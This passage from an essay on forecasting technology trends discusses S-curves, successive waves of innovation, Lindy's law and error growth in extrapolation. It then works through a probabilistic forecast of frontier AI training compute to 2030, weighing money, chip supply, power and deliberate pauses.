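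Burg and Ausubel also fitted an S-curve to the six waves, which they call a speculative leap. On that curve, density would level off after one or possibly two more waves. Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell processor has two pieces of silicon, each with about 104 billion transistors. The machines that print chips cannot expose more than about 858 square millimetres at once, so the density is at least 120 million transistors per square millimetre, 12 times the sixth wave's ceiling. The comparison is rough because graphics processors tend to be denser than Intel's chips, but something like a seventh wave has evidently arrived.

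### Irregular steps

In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies from four markets and found that a single S-curve described their histories poorly. Performance typically stayed level for a long time and then improved sharply. Some rival technologies overtook each other more than once, and others never did. This differs from the usual account, in which each technology follows an S-curve and the new one starts below the old one, overtakes it once and ends above it.

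Sood and Tellis give an example from lighting. Gas-discharge lamps stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, gas discharge improved enough to regain the lead. A forecaster who assumed the plateau was permanent would have dismissed the technology too early.

The same researchers and two statisticians later turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which predicts the size of the next improvement and the wait before it. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) compared it with eight other models on 25 technologies in six markets, using 804 yearly observations. Step And Wait predicted performance better than smooth curves, including exponentials and three kinds of S-curve. Moore's law did not hold for every technology even within a single market.

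They also found that newer technologies improved faster than old ones, and that technologies with more competitors improved in smaller steps with longer gaps between them. Technologies with long gaps between past improvements still tended to improve in large steps. A few years without improvement are therefore weak evidence that a technology has reached its limit, especially if it has plateaued before.

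### Kurzweil against Modis

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to invent a new technology whenever an existing one nears a barrier, and progress as a whole to keep accelerating. He published this idea in 1999 as the "law of accelerating returns". His main example is the computing power that a dollar buys, which has grown for more than a century through several kinds of machine. The seven latest points on an updated version of his chart of this growth are all Nvidia graphics processors.

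In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecaster Modis (2012) argues that a chain of S-curves traces out a larger S-curve, which also levels off. In his model, each small S-curve lasts longest around the middle of the large one, and successors replace one another faster towards the end, so the length of product life cycles can be used to estimate how near the end is. If life cycles have shrunk to 30% of their longest, the technology behind the products is about 87% exhausted under this model.

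Modis also argues that a trend cannot seriously affect society until it has passed about a tenth of its ceiling. From examples such as oil and population, he concludes that a trend Kurzweil finds dramatic has at most about 14-fold growth left. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a technology's effect on society depends on how people use it, not on how much further it can grow.

Both made predictions that people can now check. Kurzweil's in this table come from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*:

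| Prediction | Record |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil: life expectancy above 100 by 2019 | About 73 worldwide |
| Kurzweil: by 2019, computers mostly project images onto the retina | People still mostly use screens |
| Kurzweil: machines routinely pass the Turing test by 2029 | Chatbots had passed some versions by 2025 |
| Modis: less than eightfold growth left in transistors per chip | About 34-fold by 2024, for one piece of silicon |
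| Modis: internet use stops at 72% in the US and little above 67% in the EU | Over 90% in both |
| Modis: internet use elsewhere reaches a ceiling of 33% within ten years | About 60% by 2022 |
| Modis: Windows versions replace one another ever faster until the late 2020s | Windows 10 lasted longer than Windows XP, the previous longest |

The transistor figure compares Blackwell with Intel's Poulson, a 2012 processor with 3.1 billion transistors. Modis did expect internet use in poorer countries to rise again, but only after a decade of slow growth, which did not happen. He has also had successes, such as an S-curve he fitted to US deaths from AIDS up to 1988. It gave a ceiling of 2.3% of all deaths, and the data followed the curve until about 1995, after which the number of deaths fell.

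Modis's best-known forecast concerns 28 milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumes that all are equally important, and defines importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. So if the change doubles from one milestone to the next, the time until the next one halves, as in Solomonoff's example. Modis's exponential fit put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with infinite change by about 2023. His logistic fit put the next two in 2033 and 2078.

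The exponential version of Modis's forecast has clearly failed, but Modis fitted that curve himself, so its failure doesn't count against Kurzweil, who dates the singularity to 2045. Nobody can test the logistic version until people agree on what counts as a milestone. Many would now count modern AI, which arrived about a decade before the logistic version's date of 2033. Modis concedes that the bias towards recent events in such lists may explain the whole pattern.

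Kurzweil's claim that a new technology will extend the trend is wrong as a general law. No successor extended the trend in the airspeed record, or in processor clock speeds once Dennard scaling ended, and heat-assisted disks came too late to keep storage on its old trend. Modis is right that nothing guarantees another S-curve. But the ceiling for a whole series of technologies is even harder to estimate than the ceiling for one, because each technology supplies only about one data point. Modis's own estimates were mostly much too low.

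### A multi-wave model of AI

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of successive waves to AI. They fit the sum of three logistic curves to the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The waves have midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024, and the third is by far the largest. They expect the third wave to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. A separate fit to the number of AI papers gives similar dates.

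These data are a poor measure of what AI can do, because the number of notable systems could stop growing while each new system became far more capable. The midpoint also falls just after the last measurement, where fits to unfinished growth tend to put it. The end date depends on that midpoint, because Jin and colleagues treat a wave as finished two standard deviations after the midpoint, when it has reached 97% of its ceiling.

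Their own comparison of models also undercuts the conclusion that a singularity is far off. For all notable systems, the three waves scored 168.55 (lower is better), almost the same as the 168.88 for the log-periodic formula that Sornette uses to date critical points. The plain exponential did much worse, at 443.68. The data therefore count against a single exponential since 1950, but they can hardly distinguish a series of fading waves from an approaching critical point.

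### Looking for the next method

The most useful evidence of a successor is a working prototype, because a forecaster can measure its performance and how fast it is improving. Suppose that the present method will reach its ceiling in five years. The next table shows how long the record then stands still before the successor passes that ceiling:

| Successor's level now, relative to the old ceiling | Pause if it doubles every year | Pause if it doubles every two years |
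|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | none | 1.6 years |
| 1/100 | 1.6 years | 8.3 years |
| 1/1,000 | 5 years | 15 years |

Without a prototype, the forecaster has no starting level for this calculation and should allow for a long pause in the trend. If there is a prototype, its ceiling matters too, and the forecaster has to estimate it from physics or engineering.

Laboratory performance can also be a poor guide to when people will adopt a technology. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Makes Emerging Technologies Click* describes research by Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor into why some new technologies take over quickly and others need decades. They looked at the surrounding ecosystem as well as the competing technologies. For example, an electric car needs chargers, and drivers may wait for those before buying one, even if the car is better.

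Somebody also has to pay to develop the successor, and demand can rise or fall. Modis expected computing power to fall far short of Kurzweil's forecasts, mostly because people would no longer want so much of it, just as they had stopped asking for faster cars. Burg and Ausubel suggested in 2021 that AI might create a large enough market to pay for another wave of denser chips, and AI companies have since become some of the largest buyers of advanced chips. A forecaster should look for buyers who would pay for the next tenfold improvement, including buyers outside the technology's present market.

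A long forecast may need several new technologies to take over in turn. If each of three has an independent 80% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all three do is 51%. Past takeovers are some evidence that the chance for each is high, but forecasters mostly study trends that have lasted, which are the ones whose successors happened to arrive.

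## Writing the forecast, with AI training compute as an example

The checks produce results such as a rough ceiling, a minimum delay and the odds that a successor arrives on time. Forecasters have to turn these into a curve and a range, and they disagree about whether the curve should bend.

### Whether to draw the bend

Some forecasters argue that an exponential forecast is incomplete unless it says where the growth ends. Growth always stops, so a chart that rises forever will eventually be wrong, and readers may invest as if the growth would last. Leaving out the end does not avoid the error, just as an investor who made no prediction about a crash still loses money in one. Naming a limit also forces the forecaster to work out which input will run out first.

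Others reply that guessing a ceiling only adds error. A builder laying out a ten-metre garden wall treats the ground as flat because the Earth's curvature makes no difference over that distance, and correcting for the wrong curvature would make the wall worse.

Suppose that a technology at first doubled every two years. The table compares two forecasts for ten years from now, a plain exponential and an S-curve with a guessed ceiling of ten times the present level:

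| True ceiling, relative to the present | Actual growth | Plain exponential | S-curve with the guessed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8-fold | 4.1 times too high | correct |
| 100 | 24-fold | 31% too high | 3.1 times too low |
| 1,000 | 31-fold | 3% too high | 4.0 times too low |

Leaving out a ceiling can make a forecast about as inaccurate as including a wrong one. A forecast should therefore include a ceiling if it can be estimated from evidence other than the growth curve, but not if it was merely fitted to the curve before the inflection point.

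Exponential growth moves a quantity towards the point where the exponential no longer fits. A quantity that doubles every five months and stands at a hundredth of its ceiling would reach that ceiling in less than three years. An exponential forecast should therefore stop at a stated date and give a range of possible ceilings for the years after that.

### The equal-duration rule

Sometimes nobody understands the process well enough to estimate a ceiling. For this case, Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law as a default, which is to expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. The essay compares two geysers, one that last erupted ten minutes ago and one that last erupted 100,000 years ago. The rule gives the first an 86% chance of erupting within the next hour and the second a chance of about one in 900 million.

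The rule follows from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. Say the trend has lasted t years and will last T years in total. The fraction t/T is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next s years if T is less than t + s, which means that t/T is more than t/(t + s). The chance of this is

1 − t/(t + s)

Astral Codex Ten dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. Other periods work in the same way:

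| Further years | Chance that the trend has ended |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 20 | 74% |
| 63 | 90% |

Astral Codex Ten uses the rule against people who expect AI to level off soon, and argues that they need either a model of the process or a reason to reject the default. But the rule is equally a problem for people who project the trend far ahead, since it gives the trend only a 26% chance of lasting another 20 years.

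The 22% is less certain than it looks, because it depends on treating the seven further years as a median rather than a mean. The mean under this rule is infinite, since there is a small chance of enormous durations. A similar rule with a mean of seven further years gives a 40% chance of an end within two years.

The present may not be a random moment either. People often start asking how long a trend will last once it has grown large enough to affect them. If they become more likely to ask in proportion to the trend's age, the chance that it ends within two years is again 40%. If they ask mostly while the trend is new, and lose interest steadily until it ends, the chance is 5%.

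The result also depends on the starting date. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up in September 2024, and counting from then puts the chance of another change within two years at almost 50%. The rule also assumes that the forecaster has no idea how long such things usually last, so it would give a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180. It is a starting point for a forecaster with no other evidence, and any new evidence should move the forecast away from it.

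### How errors grow with distance

A technology can also drift away from its trend line without the trend ending. Farmer and Lafond measured this drift in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), using the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk, in which it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate.

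Let K be the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of past yearly changes the forecaster has, and τ (tau) the number of years ahead. The expected squared error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which add K² each year. The second comes from error in the estimated yearly change. The forecaster averages m noisy yearly changes, which leaves a squared error of K²/m, and projecting the estimate τ years ahead multiplies that squared error by τ². The second term exceeds the first when τ is greater than m, meaning the forecast covers more years than the past record.

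For solar panels K is about 0.15. With that figure, the typical error is a factor of:

| Years ahead | Record of 5 years | Record of 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.4 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each based on the previous five changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Doubling the squared error turns the 4.5 in the table into 8.3. Over long periods, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though up to 11 years ahead the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

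The test makes extrapolation look slightly more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. Someone forecasting in the middle of the record could not have known which ones to drop. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so forecasts of faster exponentials need wider ranges.

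Using a second forecasting method may not help much. Wright's law predicts cost from total units produced instead of the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when either Wright's law or a date-based law gives a forecast that is too high, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. If production grows exponentially, the two laws predict the same curve. Tsai and colleagues know of no method that the field generally accepts as the best.

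### The trend in training compute

The compute used to train the largest AI models is a good subject for a worked forecast because it has grown very fast and depends on things outsiders can count. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that this compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold annual growth means doubling every 5.2 months.

Two trends account for most of this growth. The cost of a training run has risen 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Together, these rates would increase training compute 5.2-fold a year.

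Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, written FLOP. The largest run with a known figure is Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies have published little since, so nobody outside them knows whether the trend has held. Extending the trend gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The forecast below counts all stages of training and covers models released by the end of 2030. If the trend continues, the largest would take about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 625 times the 2026 estimate.

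The nearest **resource ceiling** is money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. If spending kept growing 4x per year, in four more years it would reach $10 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of world output. By the time-to-ceiling formula, it would reach $400 billion a year in spring 2028 and $1 trillion around the end of that year. The slowdown should therefore come before 2030, even if one company could spend as much as $1 trillion a year.

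The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power of the companies that use them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. Starting from 20%, the two companies would have about 80% within five years if both rates continued. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's total.

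That date may come sooner. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's stock of AI compute grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022, but the compute of newly sold chips has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock's growth rate has to fall towards that of sales. If that rate fell to 2.5-fold a year, the two companies would reach 80% in three years. Epoch AI sees hints that sales growth is slowing further, though this may only be a lull between chip generations.

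The electricity requirement leads to a similar conclusion. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP would need the equivalent of 250 million H100s for a year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI ran about 1.7 million on 1.9 gigawatts. If compute per watt improves by a third each year, the 2030 run would draw about 65 gigawatts. In July 2026, all the world's AI computing drew tens of gigawatts, as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

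Training compute is an input, so its growth depends on whether companies keep finding it worth buying. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Returns are therefore not diminishing yet, though much of the gain came from a new way of using compute.

The financial returns are less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026 (Josh You and Lynette Bye, *An update on AI's most important number*, 2026). But a panel of experts convened by Stanford University concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". The panel also thinks new high-quality data is running short and expects companies to rely more on better algorithms and smaller models (Constantin, *Stanford's 100-year AI study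 says scaling is running out of road*, 2026).

A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. In *The Compute Crunch*, Ojha quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explaining that companies therefore have to order compute before they know their future revenue. The delay also helps forecasters, because most large sites that will be running in 2028 are already under construction.

The compute of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and in November 2026 the record was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, the record would reach 6 million in January 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI lists for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million. The gap suggests a slowdown but does not prove one, because companies can train one model across several sites and the list may miss some projects.

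Training runs have also been getting longer, by a factor of 1.4 a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs could last a full year by about 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036, and are unlikely to get longer than that. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to 3.6-fold.

**Density.** Training runs that use more chips have more breakdowns. If each chip fails once in five years, a run on 10,000 chips has a failure about every four hours, and a run on 1.5 million has one about every two minutes. Engineers can design around these failures, but they have to get better at it with every generation. Data centers also compete with their neighbors for power and water. In November 2026, US voters voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

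If the trend crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, the cause will most likely be funding. Investment by five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders. Lenders watch one another, and if enough of them withdrew, the rest might follow with little warning. AI that speeds up AI research could raise demand for compute, but data centers take time to build, so the effect on this trend before 2029 would probably be small.

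**Successor.** The next generations of chips are already on the way, and the 49% yearly improvement depends on their arrival. Nothing in sight would make computation much cheaper than that. For forecasts of AI capabilities, however, better software also counts as a successor. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as much as its raw compute. Capabilities could therefore keep rising at the present rate after growth in training compute slows.

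### Deliberate restraint

None of the seven checks covers a company that could train a larger model but decides not to. In late November 2026, Amodei called for laws to slow the development of the most advanced AI and announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). One reader asked whether the pause fell at a natural break between models, which outsiders cannot check.

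When compute grows fivefold a year, a single six-week delay makes the largest run on a given date about 17% smaller. That hardly matters in a forecast whose range covers a factor of ten or more. Repeated delays would matter much more, because if a new generation normally came every year and each one added another six weeks of delay, growth would fall to 4.2-fold a year.

The effect on capabilities may be even smaller, because research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. In the same forecasting model, this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Neither measure would visibly change the trend in training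 compute, but a legal limit on compute could end it.

### How recent AI forecasts turned out

Before setting probabilities, a forecaster should check which way similar forecasts have erred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were among those who predicted the slowest progress, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, since what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

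| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
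| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly test scores rise once they leave the bottom of the scale. Going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

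Most of these misses stem from the 2024 speed-up, so they are not independent, and 18 months is a short period. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Most importantly, Todd scored forecasts of AI capabilities and revenue, not of training compute. His results are a reason to widen the forecast range toward faster growth, but they do not make a $10 trillion budget more likely.

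### Probabilities for 2028 and 2030

The checks suggest that growth will slow in stages. OpenAI expects its data centers to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power would grow 2.5-fold a year and its compute about 3.3-fold. The next table assumes that a company devotes a constant share of its chips to its largest run:

| Stage | Yearly growth in the company's compute | Yearly growth in run length | Yearly growth in training compute |
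|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plans for 2026 and 2027 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| The company grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Spending on chips stops growing | 1.5, eventually | 1 | 1.5 |

Two years in the first row, one in the second and one in the third give 175-fold growth by the end of 2030, or 3.6-fold a year. The share of chips used for training could also fall. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that customers' demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

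A 90% range of a factor of five either way, from 35-fold to 875-fold, seems reasonable. The uncertainty in the past growth rate alone amounts to a factor of two or more over four years, and the unknown starting level, funding and policy add to it. Let "continuing" mean average growth of fourfold to sixfold a year, the interval for past growth. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chances for 2030 are 65% for bending, 33% for continuing and 2% for accelerating. Todd's results justify moving a few points to the last of these. For 2028 the central estimate is 21-fold, well inside the continuing range:

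| Average growth from the end of 2026 | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Bending: less than fourfold a year | 35% | 65% |
| Continuing: fourfold to sixfold | 55% | 30% |
| Accelerating: more than sixfold | 10% | 5% |

The forecast should also state numerical thresholds so that others can score it. For 2030, the trend is bending if the largest training run is below 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP and accelerating if it is above 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimates.

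The equal-duration rule would give a 36% chance of any change within four years. The 65% forecast is higher because of the evidence about money, chips and construction, so a reader who distrusts that evidence would have reason to choose a lower figure. Epoch AI describes the main trends as likely to continue through 2030, but its May 2026 newsletter concludes that compute growth cannot last unless AI transforms the economy.

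The forecast should say in advance what would change it. Revenue is the most useful early sign, because it pays for the next round of data centers:

| Growth in OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue during 2027 | Chance of this | Chance of bending by 2030 if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5-fold | 25% | 85% |
| 1.5-fold to threefold | 45% | 65% |
| More than threefold | 30% | 50% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the middle column, is about 65%, as it must be. If every possible result would raise the figure, the forecaster should raise it now.

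Chip sales and construction sites are the other indicators to watch. A bend in the trend would be more likely if newly sold compute grew less than twofold a year, and less likely if it grew more than 3.5-fold. By the end of 2028, most of the large sites that could train a model for release in 2030 will be under construction, so a forecaster will be able to count them.
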